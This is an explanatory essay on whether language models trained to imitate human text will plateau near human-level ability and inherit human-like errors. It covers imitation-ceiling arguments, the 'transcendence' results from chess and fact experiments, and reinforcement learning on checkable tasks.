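# Will Large Language Models Plateau Short of Superhuman Performance? Imitation, Human-Like Errors and Reliability

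## What the question asks, and how language models are trained

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, that learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. People wrote most of the text these models learn from, which raises two doubts about how far the technology can go. The first is that a system that learns by copying people ought to stop improving somewhere near the level of the best of them. The second is that it will presumably copy their mistakes too, so it can't be trusted to do important work unchecked; people's important work is usually checked for the same reason.

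People often raise the two doubts together, but either could be right without the other. One model might outperform every living mathematician on its best attempts and still get one routine job in fifty wrong, while another might never get better than a decent bookkeeper but be reliable enough to work unsupervised. Both doubts are based on how developers train these models.

### From predicted words to checked answers

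Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, a model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Jagged Intelligence*, a Yale Review essay on the uneven abilities of LLMs, uses the example "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he…". Here *grapes* and *apocalypse* should get probabilities near zero, while *deserved* and *expected* should get much higher ones. Suppose the model gives *deserved* a probability of 0.20, and the writer did use that word. A separate program, the optimizer, then calculates which of the network's connection strengths (its weights) to change, and by how much, to make that probability slightly higher next time. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, repeats this step an enormous number of times on more text.

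*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of training methods, writes the objective as the quantity

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \log P_{\theta}(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

which training tries to make as large as possible. Here θ stands for the weights, x_t for the token at position t, and x_{<t} for everything before it. Flip the sign and average over tokens, and the result is the prediction loss. A probability of 0.20 on the right token costs 1.61 (the negative natural logarithm of 0.20), a probability of 0.50 costs 0.69, and certainty costs nothing.

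The "right" answer here is whatever the writer wrote, which need not be true or clever. If the writer added up a column of figures wrongly, training penalizes a model that gives the correct total. Both doubts arise from scoring models this way.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers therefore fine-tune it on demonstrations, which are instructions paired with good responses. They train the model to predict the responses by the same rule as in pretraining, so it is still learning to imitate, but from chosen examples.

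Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model produces an answer, something grades it, and training makes well-graded behaviour more likely. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) distinguishes two sources for the grade. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it comes from a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is used for tasks with checkable answers, a fixed rule compares the output with a reference answer. Developers use this method heavily for mathematics and programming, and it is the main way they produce reasoning models, which write out long intermediate work before they answer.

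Whether language models face a ceiling depends heavily on how they are graded in training. Pretraining and demonstrations teach a model to match human writing, and human feedback teaches it to produce what people prefer. On checkable tasks, the model is trained to reach a correct result, even if nobody has written down how to get there. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier gains came mostly from bigger models and more data, but since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computation at the time of use. An argument about imitation therefore covers less of what goes into current models than it did for models a few years ago.

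"Next-token predictor" describes how a model learns, not what it computes once it has learned. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares training to evolution, which shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, although a person doing long division is thinking about neither. The essay also describes research at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, on how the model predicts where a line of text will break. The researchers found that Claude represents quantities such as the position in the line as points on curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves. This method would be hard to guess from the training objective. An argument for a ceiling therefore has to rest on what training rewards, not on the label "next-token predictor".

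### The ceiling claim and the reliability claim

The strongest argument for an imitation ceiling is that a model improves by closing the gap between its writing and people's. While it writes worse than people do, every gain in prediction brings its work closer to theirs, so its ability rises, perhaps very fast. That gap has closed once the model nears the level of the best people in the training text. Even if it could then find a better proof than any mathematician in its data, training would not reward it for producing that proof, because the mathematician would not have written it and it would count as a wrong prediction. On this view, the steep rise from incoherent text to expert-like prose is poor evidence about what comes next, because the model was approaching a fixed target.

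*My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini, 2025) lists a blunter version among the limits that people have proposed for LLMs, which is that their output can only be less intelligent than their training data. Nicholas Carlini is a computer scientist who studies the security of these models and says he dismissed them as toys for years. He objects that physics explains why a taller tower will never reach the Moon, but no comparable law is known for language models. He still expects something fundamental to get in the way of exponential growth, though he has no idea what it will be.

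The reliability claim starts from how institutions check people's work. A hospital counts the swabs after an operation even though the surgeon almost never leaves one behind, and a bank asks for a second signature even when it trusts the first signer. These checks exist because competent people occasionally make mistakes and often don't notice them. If models make mistakes in the same way, they need the same checks, and a higher average score does not by itself remove that need. A higher score may even make things worse, because people stop checking. Carlini's main worry is that models will make things up so rarely that companies put them in charge of important decisions, until one mistake is catastrophic.

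This claim concludes that models need supervision from the premise that they err as people do, but the conclusion depends on the premise less than it seems to. The Yale Review essay disputes the premise, calling the failures of LLMs unhumanlike, bizarre and hard to predict. If that is correct, supervision looks more necessary, and human-like error might well be the optimistic case, because existing checks are tuned to human mistakes. A senior doctor, for example, knows where juniors tend to go wrong.

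### What could level off

"Plateau" can refer to at least three different curves, and only one of them is certain to flatten.

That one is prediction loss. The writer of the sentence about the professor could have put *deserved* or *expected*, and no amount of intelligence can determine which. Part of the loss comes from this freedom in what writers choose, and it remains however good the predictor gets. A flattening loss curve on its own is therefore weak evidence about ability, and training after pretraining can change what a model can do without targeting this loss.

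The ceiling claim is about a different curve, the best achievable performance. This is what a model can do with every advantage, such as plenty of time, good tools and several attempts with a checker to pick out the one that worked. Test scores are a proxy for it, but they can't go above 100%, so on an easy enough test every curve goes flat even if the models are still improving.

Reliability is how dependable a system's ordinary work is. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, take their definition from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A reliable system gives the same result when run again (consistency), copes with a reworded request or a broken tool (robustness), gives some warning of likely failures (predictability), and does limited harm when it fails (safety). They treat these properties as separate from raw capability.

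Some arithmetic shows how much peak ability and reliability can differ. Suppose two agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) each succeed 90% of the time. The steady agent solves nine out of ten kinds of task on every attempt and always fails at the tenth. The erratic agent has a 90% chance of success on each attempt at any task, independent of its other attempts. Each agent gets five tries at every task.

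| | Average success | Tasks solved at least once in five tries | Tasks solved all five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady agent | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Erratic agent | 90% | 99.999% | 59% |

The erratic agent is close to perfect if judged by its best attempts. Someone who needs the job done every time would choose the steady agent and not give it the tenth task. Rabanser and colleagues make the related point that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant when a person reviews its output, but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

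### Better than whom, and at what

The term "human level" doesn't specify the task, as Carlini points out, or which humans are the comparison. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) tries to define "artificial general intelligence" and uses a well-educated adult as its standard. Morris and colleagues, in their "Levels of AGI", compare systems with skilled adults instead. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) restates their levels: a competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an expert system the 90th and a virtuoso the 99th.

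Most claims about "superhuman" performance are relative to one of four standards: the typical person, the typical expert in the field, the best expert, or a team. The word has no definite meaning until someone says which standard they mean. A team does not fit on a percentile scale of individuals, because its members pool what they know and catch each other's mistakes.

A competition at MIT shows how much the result depends on the choice of human baseline. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, used it to measure human performance on FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that about forty strong undergraduates and subject experts, in eight teams, had four and a half hours and internet access for 23 problems. The average team solved 19% of them. OpenAI's o4-mini, which newer models have long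 since replaced, solved 22% of the same problems. Individual teams generally scored between 13% and 26%, so the model scored above the average team but below the best. If a problem counts as solved when any of the eight teams solved it, the human score is 35%.

The model was superhuman compared with an average team of gifted people, but not compared with the best team or all the teams combined. Neither the average nor the combined score is the correct standard. The combined score favors the humans, as Epoch AI concedes, because it gives them eight attempts at each problem and the model only one. The average is lower because no team had an expert in all four of the advanced subjects.

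Epoch AI designed the competition to test reasoning more than knowledge. It considered AI systems already far more knowledgeable than any mathematician, so it chose problems that needed less background or that suited the participants' own training. The model was also faster, taking roughly 5 to 20 minutes a problem, while participants who answered a survey had spent about 40 minutes on average on their favourite one. A model can be broader, faster and cheaper than any living person without doing any single piece of work better than a good specialist would. Such a model would change many jobs, but it would still be compatible with an imitation ceiling, which is a limit on depth of ability.

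A model that can make many fast, cheap attempts gets better results when something can pick out the good ones. A fair test of the claim that models will plateau short of superhuman performance therefore has to state how many attempts the model gets and what selects among them.

### What would count as evidence

A plateau alone would not establish the ceiling claim, because plateaus have other causes. Carlini mentions shortages of data, computing power and money, and compares LLMs to the American space programme, which stalled after the Moon landings when its share of the federal budget fell. If imitation sets the ceiling, progress should slow near the level of the best humans in one skill after another, even on tests that can measure higher performance and while investment continues. A shortage of money would not explain why progress slowed at that level in particular. Evidence that models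 trained only to imitate had levelled off while models also trained on checkable tasks kept improving would also support the claim, although the ceiling would then matter little for the systems that companies sell.

A model that beat the best experts on work that independent judges can verify would be evidence against the claim, provided the experts had all the time they wanted and wide reading and fast typing did not explain the win. Carlini urges people who believe in a fundamental limit to commit in advance to a specific result that would change their minds, which seems sensible given how often people have changed such standards.

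The reliability claim would gain support if models failed on the questions people fail on, and if their consistency stayed well behind their peak performance as the peak rose. If their mistakes turned out to be unlike human ones, that would refute only the premise. Refuting the conclusion as well would require failures to become rare and mild enough, when prompts are reworded and runs are repeated, to meet the standard a field sets for unsupervised work. That standard varies enormously between fields. Rabanser and colleagues cite the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and most office work has no stated figure.

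## Theory: does learning from human text cap ability at human level?

Owen Cotton-Barratt (2023), in *On the future of language models*, thinks that a model that has only learned to predict human writing should improve more slowly somewhere near the best human performance. Such a model can explain physics because it emulates people who can. People who expect AI to pass human level quickly often argue that there is nothing special about that level, since a fast-improving chess program goes from club player to grandmaster and keeps going. But nothing in the chess program's method refers to people, and Cotton-Barratt thinks the argument fails for a model that learns by predicting what people write. He calls it a mistake in principle to extend the trend from OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4 (2023) into the far superhuman range.

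He makes an exception for abilities that come from the training process itself. A model doesn't copy its skill at learning a language or generalising from patterns from anyone's writing, so that skill could exceed human level without stalling there, whereas its knowledge of the law comes from lawyers. This distinction is hard to maintain, because good legal advice depends partly on generalising from patterns.

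A commenter on the essay pointed out that much depends on the data. If you train the same kind of network on readings from weather stations, its accuracy will have nothing to do with how well people predict those readings. The same is true of server logs and DNA sequences, and there is plenty of both online.

### Three levels and two ways out

Cotton-Barratt separates three things that "language model" could mean. The first is an actual model, such as GPT-4. The second, which he calls WText, is the best model anyone could build from all existing human writing with ideal methods and a large but finite amount of computation, say a year of all the world's current computing power. The third, WOmega, is the true distribution that human writing comes from, which he imagines as the pooled writing of our world and many slightly different ones, including some slightly ahead of ours in time. Actual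 models approximate WText, which approximates WOmega.

WOmega is already superhuman. To continue any document as its writer would have, it would need something like a model of every writer's psychology. Cotton-Barratt thinks it would probably have much unstated knowledge about the world, perhaps more than humanity does, and could tell which untried scientific theories are plausible next steps. It would be less useful for radically new science, because a document describing it is more likely to be fiction or a mistake than a report from an advanced civilisation.

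Much of this disappears in more limited models. WText learns only from what people actually wrote, so it has too little information about things they have described only a handful of times or described badly. Actual models learn from less text and learn it less well, and Cotton-Barratt compares them to a drunk version of WText. Because the target is far above human level, his case for a slowdown has to rest on how far short of it real models fall, and on their getting most of their abilities by copying.

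One shortfall comes from how the network computes. It produces each token in a single forward pass, one run of calculation through its layers, and a hard token gets no more calculation than an easy one. Most people know that 3 × 7 is 21 without working it out, but they need a procedure for long division. A forward pass has plenty of room for recall and quick heuristics but little for following a procedure. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of dividing a 352-digit number by a 219-digit one and finding the remainder. WOmega would probably get it right most of the time, while WText would almost always get it wrong, unless there is a shortcut he doesn't know of.

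This limit matters less now than it did in 2023 because reasoning models write out their working at length. The model gets a new forward pass for every token and can use the earlier steps it has written. Cotton-Barratt already expected this to help significantly.

He describes two ways a model could exceed human level. One is scaffolding, which is software that feeds a model prompts, passes its answers to other tools and decides what to ask next. Scaffolding can give a model time to reflect. People's considered answers are often better than their snap judgements, so a model whose snap judgements are about as good as a person's might give superhuman answers if it could reconsider them, or answer many times and take a vote. He suspects that the limit of reflection alone might be what groups of people could do by working slowly and carefully, which is already better than most individuals can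 do. Scaffolding has no limit in principle, because enough of it could run any conventional program, although this would be wildly impractical.

The other route is fine-tuning for performance on a task. If the task has a clear measure of success, such as finding winning chess moves, enough training should let a model surpass human performance, because people no longer set the standard. He expected much less from training on a task like building a profitable company, because there is too little data. One commenter thought mathematics was also promising, since proof-checking software such as Lean can grade a proof automatically.

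The two routes can also reinforce each other. A developer could collect a model's slow, considered answers, train the next model to give them immediately, and repeat. Cotton-Barratt guessed that each round might cost between $100 million and $100 billion and bring the equivalent of years or decades of human progress, though he said this could be way off.

### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

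In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues that human intelligence is not always enough to predict text that people wrote. He suggests that the internet probably contains a list in which each entry gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes.

The entry 8,633, 89, 97 lists a product followed by its two prime factors. The writer chose 89 and 97 and multiplied them, which takes about a minute by hand. A model predicts text from left to right, so it has to factor 8,633 to give 89 a high probability. That is easy for a number this small, but nobody has published a method that can factor the product of two primes hundreds of digits long in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. Much of the internet's encryption depends on this difficulty.

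The list is hard to predict because the product comes before the primes. The predictor has to factor the product to find primes that the writer knew before starting, which makes its task harder than the writer's. If the primes came first, no amount of intelligence could tell which ones the writer would choose, and predicting the product would then take only multiplication.

Reported experiments have the same structure and more practical importance. Suppose the results section of a paper on a drug trial begins "Mean blood pressure fell by". The researchers got the next number by giving people the drug and measuring, but a model has to predict it from the description of the trial. Every improvement in the model's grasp of pharmacology lowers its loss, even beyond the researchers' own understanding, since they ran the trial because they didn't know the answer. News reports are similar. Yudkowsky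 credits Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, with the point that text reflects the processes that caused it, so learning to predict the text means learning to predict those processes.

Training still rewards improvement after a model writes as well as the best people. Some of the loss that remains at that point comes from writers' arbitrary word choices, but some comes from facts, such as those about drugs and prime numbers, that the model could learn to predict better.

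Yudkowsky similarly argues that training teaches models to predict human errors, which is different from being prone to them. An actress who knows you well could play you and make the mistakes you would make, without being as error-prone as you are. But if a base model continues a student's homework with the student's usual mistake, the total is wrong even if the model could have worked out the right one. The distinction may therefore matter little to users unless something can get the model to stop imitating the mistakes.

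### What a harder objective leaves open

In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky said he was answering only people who say that training on human text can't make a model smarter than the text. Several readers accepted this and asked what it implies about real models.

One critic saw no reason to think that existing architectures, at a realistic size and with realistic amounts of data, could ever predict text perfectly. Web pages that explain encryption include worked examples, so a perfect predictor would have to break those keys, and nobody expects a language model to do that. The objection is fair, because we can't infer what a model will learn from how hard a perfect score would be. If a teacher graded a class on predicting coin tosses, full marks would require a superhuman command of physics, but every pupil would get about half the tosses right.

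Training changes a model in small steps, and each step has to lower the loss a little, so it matters a lot whether partial understanding improves the model's predictions. It barely helps with factoring large numbers into primes, because a model that half understands factoring still gets the digits wrong. With drug trials, each gain in understanding helps. A model that knows a type of drug lowers blood pressure can rule out half the possible results of a trial, and one that also knows the usual size of the effect can narrow them further. The factoring example makes the logic clearer, but the drug trials are much better evidence that training could push a real model past what people know.

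A commenter on the post agreed that the prediction task isn't capped at human intelligence but rejected the conclusions Yudkowsky drew from this. Yudkowsky had written that the task is harder than being a human. The commenter replied that human brains also predict their next sensory input, and that this task is just as unlimited if you demand perfection, but people do it only well enough to function. The commenter argued that models and people differ in the data they predict, their architecture and their limits, and that you can learn very little about what a system will do from what a perfect score would require. Yudkowsky agreed that the general comparison was false, but said he hadn't meant to make it.

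His further conclusion that models would be unlikely to think as people do, since their task is different, doesn't follow either. A model may need the least computation to predict a common human mistake if it runs the same faulty procedure. Training might then produce a model that has the fault, rather than one that only imitates it. We can't tell from theory which happens more often.

A model could also have abilities that its output doesn't show. If a perfect predictor of human text were asked to prove an unsolved conjecture, its most likely continuation would be what people usually write in that situation, which is a flawed proof. A commenter similarly argued that writing a working plan to take over the world would count as a prediction error, because no source in the training data would have produced one. Cotton-Barratt thought the right coaxing might extract some of this hidden knowledge.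 He also noted that a network stores whatever it has learned in its weights, so developers may find ways to use that knowledge other than asking for the next token. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers is an obvious candidate.

Another commenter presented AI researcher Yann LeCun's argument that being very good at predicting the next token doesn't guarantee good long answers. The model learned from text that people wrote, but as it writes, its own output makes up more and more of its input. If it wrongly writes in a chess commentary that a queen has been captured, it continues as if that were true. If each token had a one in a thousand chance of permanently derailing the answer, 63% of thousand-token answers would derail. But this assumes that the model can't recover from its errors. People go back and fix slips as they write, and the calculation wouldn't apply to a model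 that did the same.

### Copying what people know and copying how they learn

Steven Byrnes, in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, argues that imitation can't pass on the human ability to build new understanding over years. He means a process that permanently changes the learner, not just keeping track of new facts. Twenty years in a career change a person this way, as a million games against itself change AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games.

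Byrnes's example uses a program that learns the Atari game Breakout by trial and error, adjusting its own weights as it goes. A transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, is trained to predict the program's moves as the program improves over a million steps. The transformer's weights are then frozen, as developers usually do before they release a model. To keep improving as the program would have, the transformer has to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes using only its temporary working state. Byrnes thinks this is impossible in practice. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could consider every possible program and would find the actual learning algorithm, but training a transformer can only find the fixed set of weights that comes closest. He concludes that a model can imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying category theory, but can't imitate how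 Joe learns during that month, at least not in a way that would carry over to Joe spending years building a new field.

In the discussion below the post, Byrnes proposes a test in which a model is trained on data without linear algebra or anything that depends on it, then given linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. He predicts that it would fail to answer tricky questions that go beyond the textbooks. Understanding eigenvectors requires knowing what a matrix is, and the model would have to get from nothing to eigenvectors within each forward pass. Writing notes to itself wouldn't help, because on the next pass they would be more text about concepts it doesn't have. A human student, by contrast, changes as she reads, so the notes she made last week start to make sense.

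Nobody has run this experiment, as Byrnes says. One commenter agreed that current models would fail it but thought that future ones might pass, because reinforcement learning could teach a model to end a line of thought by writing a good explanation, which could let it grasp the concept quickly when it reads the explanation later. Another commenter worried that ten years ago the same argument would have seemed to rule out tasks that take a human expert eight hours. Byrnes replied that those tasks need no real learning from anyone who has read two billion lines of code. He may be right, but his reply makes his claim harder to test, because any success can count as a recombination of things the model already knew.

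Byrnes warns against concluding that LLMs are dumb or can't scale to superintelligence. A developer could write a program that keeps updating a model's weights after release. That might work, but the continual learning would come from the program, not imitation.

### A perfect imitator scores the average

These arguments are all informal. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, restate the ceiling claim in a form they can prove. They define "transcendence" as a model scoring higher than every expert whose answers it learned from.

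Suppose that k experts answer questions. Expert i gives answer y to question x with probability f_i(y|x), and each answer earns a reward, say 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. For each training question, an expert picked at random, with equal chances for all, supplies the answer. Give the model unlimited data and let it learn any function at all. It will learn the mixture

$$\bar{f}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

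If R stands for the expected reward over a test, then averaging the probabilities averages the rewards:

$$R(\bar{f}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

Under these assumptions, a perfect imitator scores the average of the experts it imitates. If three experts score 50%, 60% and 70%, it scores 60%. This limit is lower than the one people usually worry about, which is the level of the best expert.

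The result applies to a model that samples from the distribution it learned, which means a temperature of 1. Users can lower the temperature τ. In the usual definition, this raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. (Zhang and colleagues use a slightly different formula, which has the same limit.) As τ approaches zero, the model always gives its most likely answer, which is the one that most experts would give, so imitation becomes a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues prove that the model beats the best expert at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if the majority answer does.

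If 40% of experts answer a five-option question correctly and the rest split evenly, with 15% on each wrong option, the right answer gets the most votes even though most experts are wrong. If instead 45% share one misconception, 40% are right, and the remaining 15% split evenly over the other three options, the shared wrong answer gets the most votes.

| Temperature | Chance of the right answer, errors scattered | Chance of the right answer, 45% share a misconception |
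|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 43% |
| 0.25 | 93% | 38% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 24% |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0% |

Accuracy rises slightly to 43% in the last column because a moderate reduction in temperature removes the scattered errors first. Reducing it further makes the misconception the dominant answer. At the lowest temperature each model gives the same answer every time, one always right and the other always wrong, so repeating the question won't reveal which model you have.

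On a single question, the vote does no better than the 40% of experts who knew the answer, but it outscores every expert on a long exam because no expert is among that 40% on every question.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the vote outscores the experts in two simple cases. In the first, a single expert knows everything but sometimes answers at random. If that happens 30% of the time on five-option questions, the expert scores 76%, since one random answer in five is right, while a low-temperature imitator scores close to 100%. In the second, each expert knows one field perfectly and guesses elsewhere. Two such experts would each score 60% on an exam split evenly between their fields. Because guesses are spread across all five options, the mixture of the two experts gives the right answer a probability of 60% and each wrong answer 10%. The vote is therefore right every time, even without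 information about which expert knows the field.

In practice, the wrong answers of people who don't know are less evenly spread than that, and real answers aren't multiple choice. A thousand mathematicians with the same idea for a proof would each write it differently, so picking the most likely token at each step isn't the same as picking the most popular idea. Voting on final answers, one of Cotton-Barratt's uses of scaffolding, avoids some of this problem. Zhang and colleagues confirmed the effect with chess models, but they caution that removing errors gives no evidence that a model can find a solution human experts couldn't have devised.

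### When people write about what they know

The proof that imitation only reaches the average assumes that every expert is equally likely to have answered every question. In reality, lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do, so a model that imitates the text on each subject can do better than the average expert. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this benefit "skill selection". It requires neither voting nor a low sampling temperature.

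Take two experts, a and b. On a given question their expected rewards are r_a and r_b, and the probabilities that each of them wrote the text are g_a and g_b, which add up to 1. The imitator's reward on that question is g_a r_a + g_b r_b. Averaged over the test and rearranged, that becomes

$$R_{\text{mixture}} = \frac{R_a + R_b}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r_a - r_b)(g_a - g_b)\big]$$

The expectation is positive when each expert tends to write more about the questions they are better at. Abreu and colleagues prove that the mixture can't beat both experts unless the expectation is positive. The expectation must also be larger than the gap between the two experts' scores, because the better expert's score is the average of the two plus half that gap.

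Suppose each of two specialists scores 90% in their own field and 30% in the other's, so both score 60% on a test split evenly between the fields. If specialists write 90% of the text in their own fields, an imitator that reproduces the text's mix of answers scores 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84%. It beats both specialists overall but is still worse than each of them in their own field. If the outsider instead writes 90% of the text in each field, the imitator scores 36%.

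A positive expectation isn't enough for the imitator to beat the better expert. Suppose expert a scores 95% in one field and 85% in the other, while expert b scores 30% and 90%, and 90% of each field's text again comes from whoever is better at it. The expectation is 0.28, but the gap between their overall scores of 90% and 60% is 0.30, so the imitator gets 89%, just below a. When one expert is good at nearly everything, mixing in someone else's work mostly lowers the imitator's score.

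The formula also shows that a prompt can change how much weight the model gives to different writers. If a question reads like a page from a medical journal, a doctor is more likely to have written what comes next, so the model gives more weight to what doctors write. How much this helps depends on how well good writers can be told apart from bad ones by their text.

Voting and selection both need somebody to have known the answer. Abreu and colleagues describe a further possibility, skill generalisation, in which a model answers a question that nobody who wrote its training text could. Suppose one writer knows which town a painter was born in, and another knows which river runs through that town, but neither knows both facts. A model that has learned both, and has learned to chain facts together, could name the river the painter was born beside. They argue that training favours chaining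 when it is simpler than memorising every combination separately. In their experiments with invented facts, models chained facts successfully only some of the time. Abreu and colleagues leave "skill discovery" outside their framework.

### The ceilings that survive

The imitator that scored 84% learned only from people who scored 60%, so it is wrong to claim that a model's output can only be less intelligent than its training data. A narrower version of the ceiling claim holds, because a pure imitator has no general way to beat the best specialist on that specialist's own subject. Voting can beat the specialist if the remaining errors are scattered, and combining facts can if someone has written down each fact.

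Shared errors are one remaining obstacle. If most people who write about a subject share a false belief, lowering the temperature makes the model repeat it more reliably, and selection helps only if the people who know better write more. Even if the model has learned enough from other texts to work out that the belief is false, pretraining still rewards it for predicting the belief wherever people are likely to state it.

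The other obstacle is knowledge nobody has written down. Some of it is skill that people have but can't describe well, and some is the result of experiments nobody has run. Yudkowsky's argument gives a reason to expect models to predict some of those results, because training gives them practice at predicting published ones. But a model can predict only what existing text gives it some basis for, and if Byrnes is right, it can't go on to build a new field without changing its weights.

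Neither obstacle has to cap ability at a single "human" level. The limit will be higher in a subject where experts make scattered mistakes and publish a lot than in one where they share a blind spot or teach their skill by demonstration. Both obstacles also depend on human text being the standard, and it no longer is when a model learns from checked results. A reviewer of Yudkowsky's post remarked that by 2024 the question of what a model could do after learning only to predict human text had become academic, because developers were already using so many other training methods. The question matters more in fields where nobody can easily check an answer, because models there are still graded on what people wrote or prefer.

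## Training experiments: models that only imitate, and models also trained on results

The chess website Lichess rates its players, so researchers can test whether a model trained to imitate them plays better than they do. Zhang and colleagues trained small language models, each with 50 million weights, on the written move lists of games played there in 2023. They limited one model's training data to games by players rated up to 1,000, another's to 1,300 and a third's to 1,500. Each model learned to predict what came next in text such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The text included the result of the game but not the rules of chess or the players' ratings, and the model had to infer from it where the pieces stood.

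Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three different strengths. It lost any game in which it couldn't produce a legal move in five tries. At a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always plays its most likely move, the models capped at 1,000 and 1,300 both reached ratings of about 1,500. (One passage of the paper puts the first nearer 1,450.) A player rated 450 points above an opponent should score over 90% in a long match. At a temperature of 1, where an imitator should in theory only match the average of its sources, the advantage disappeared. The model capped at 1,500 did not exceed the ratings in its training data.

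Most of the improvement came from a few positions. Zhang and colleagues took 100 games by the model capped at 1,000 and used Stockfish to compare its low-temperature moves with moves it might have played at a temperature of 1. The low temperature raised its chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, but by more than five in some. Weak players mostly make reasonable moves and occasionally a terrible one, and the majority vote filters out these scattered blunders.

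Zhang and colleagues think that the model capped at 1,500 failed because its data had too little variety. For positions that came up more than 100 times, they measured how much the players' choices of move varied, and found less variation with each higher cap. They suggest that a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1,500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2,000-rated player who does, presumably because players rated 1,500 share the same weaknesses. This explanation fits the results, but it rests on three models, and the measurement omits most of the middlegame, where almost every position is unique. Alternatively, a model this small, playing without a board, may be unable to get far past 1,500 whoever it learns from. Training a much larger model on the same games would help to separate the two explanations. Either way, the experiment only tests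 whether a model can outplay amateurs, since Lichess gives newcomers a rating of 1,500.

Abreu and colleagues ran a similar test with facts. They took the structure of a public database and gave everything in it an invented name, so that the facts could not have appeared in any model's earlier training data. They then simulated 100 experts who wrote short sentences about these facts. Each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and had a false belief about each of the others. They trained GPT-2, a small model, to predict the experts' sentences. At a temperature of zero, it got over 80% of the facts right, because the experts' errors were scattered enough that the true answer was the most common one for most facts.

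When the experts had specialities, a model could reach nearly perfect accuracy even if each expert knew only 1% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. Questions that none of the experts could answer were harder. Abreu and colleagues asked a larger model two-step questions whose two halves came from different experts' fields. It got 34% right, against 20% for a crude guessing rule, and over 60% when it was allowed to write down the intermediate step first.

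The fact experiment artificially favours the imitator, because Abreu and colleagues drew every false belief independently at random, which rules out the shared misconceptions that voting can't correct. The chess games came from real people, but chess is unusual in that one number measures skill and one bad move can decide a game. The experiments establish that an imitator can end up far better than anyone it copied, but they are a poor guide to how often that happens with a model trained on the internet.

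### Games in which winning replaced copying

Older game-playing programs allow a direct comparison between copying people and learning from results. In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go only by playing against itself. The researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. This imitator predicted professionals' moves more accurately, but the self-taught network beat it at Go within its first 24 hours of training. After 40 days, a larger self-taught version reached a rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the DeepMind program that had started from human games and beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

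DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019) played StarCraft II, a real-time strategy video game. The researchers first trained it to imitate replays by players rated above 3,500. This version reached a rating of 3,699, better than 84% of ranked players. After reinforcement learning against a league of other versions of itself, AlphaStar was better than 99.8% of ranked players. Its rating was between 5,835 and 6,275, depending on which of the game's three factions it played. The reinforcement learning still relied on human play. It started from the imitation-trained version and penalised strategies that differed greatly from human ones, because random play in such a complicated game almost never produces anything worth rewarding.

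In both games, the rules determine who won, without effort or error. A program that plays against itself also has an opponent of about the right strength at all times. Language models have neither advantage in most of the work people give them.

By 2022, language models trained only to imitate were already better than people at predicting text. That year Buck Shlegeris and colleagues asked people to guess the next token of text from the web and compared them with models. People did consistently worse than even small models such as GPT-3 Ada, one of the weakest versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered. But these models were still worse than people at most of what people wanted from them, such as answering questions and writing code. Skill at guessing a writer's choice of words does little to help a model write a proof or a program. Training on results rewards the useful task directly.

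### How training on results works

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, reduces the method to generating several attempts, evaluating them with an outside signal, and raising the probability of the reasoning that succeeded. Suppose the task is a competition maths problem with a known answer. The model writes 16 solutions at a fairly high temperature, so that they differ. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 or 0. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a standard recipe, the trainer then scores each attempt against the rest of its group:

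$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, and r̄ and σ_r are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four of the 16 attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The optimizer changes the weights to make the tokens in correct solutions more likely and those in wrong solutions less likely, by amounts that depend on these scores. Training repeats this process on other problems for thousands of steps.

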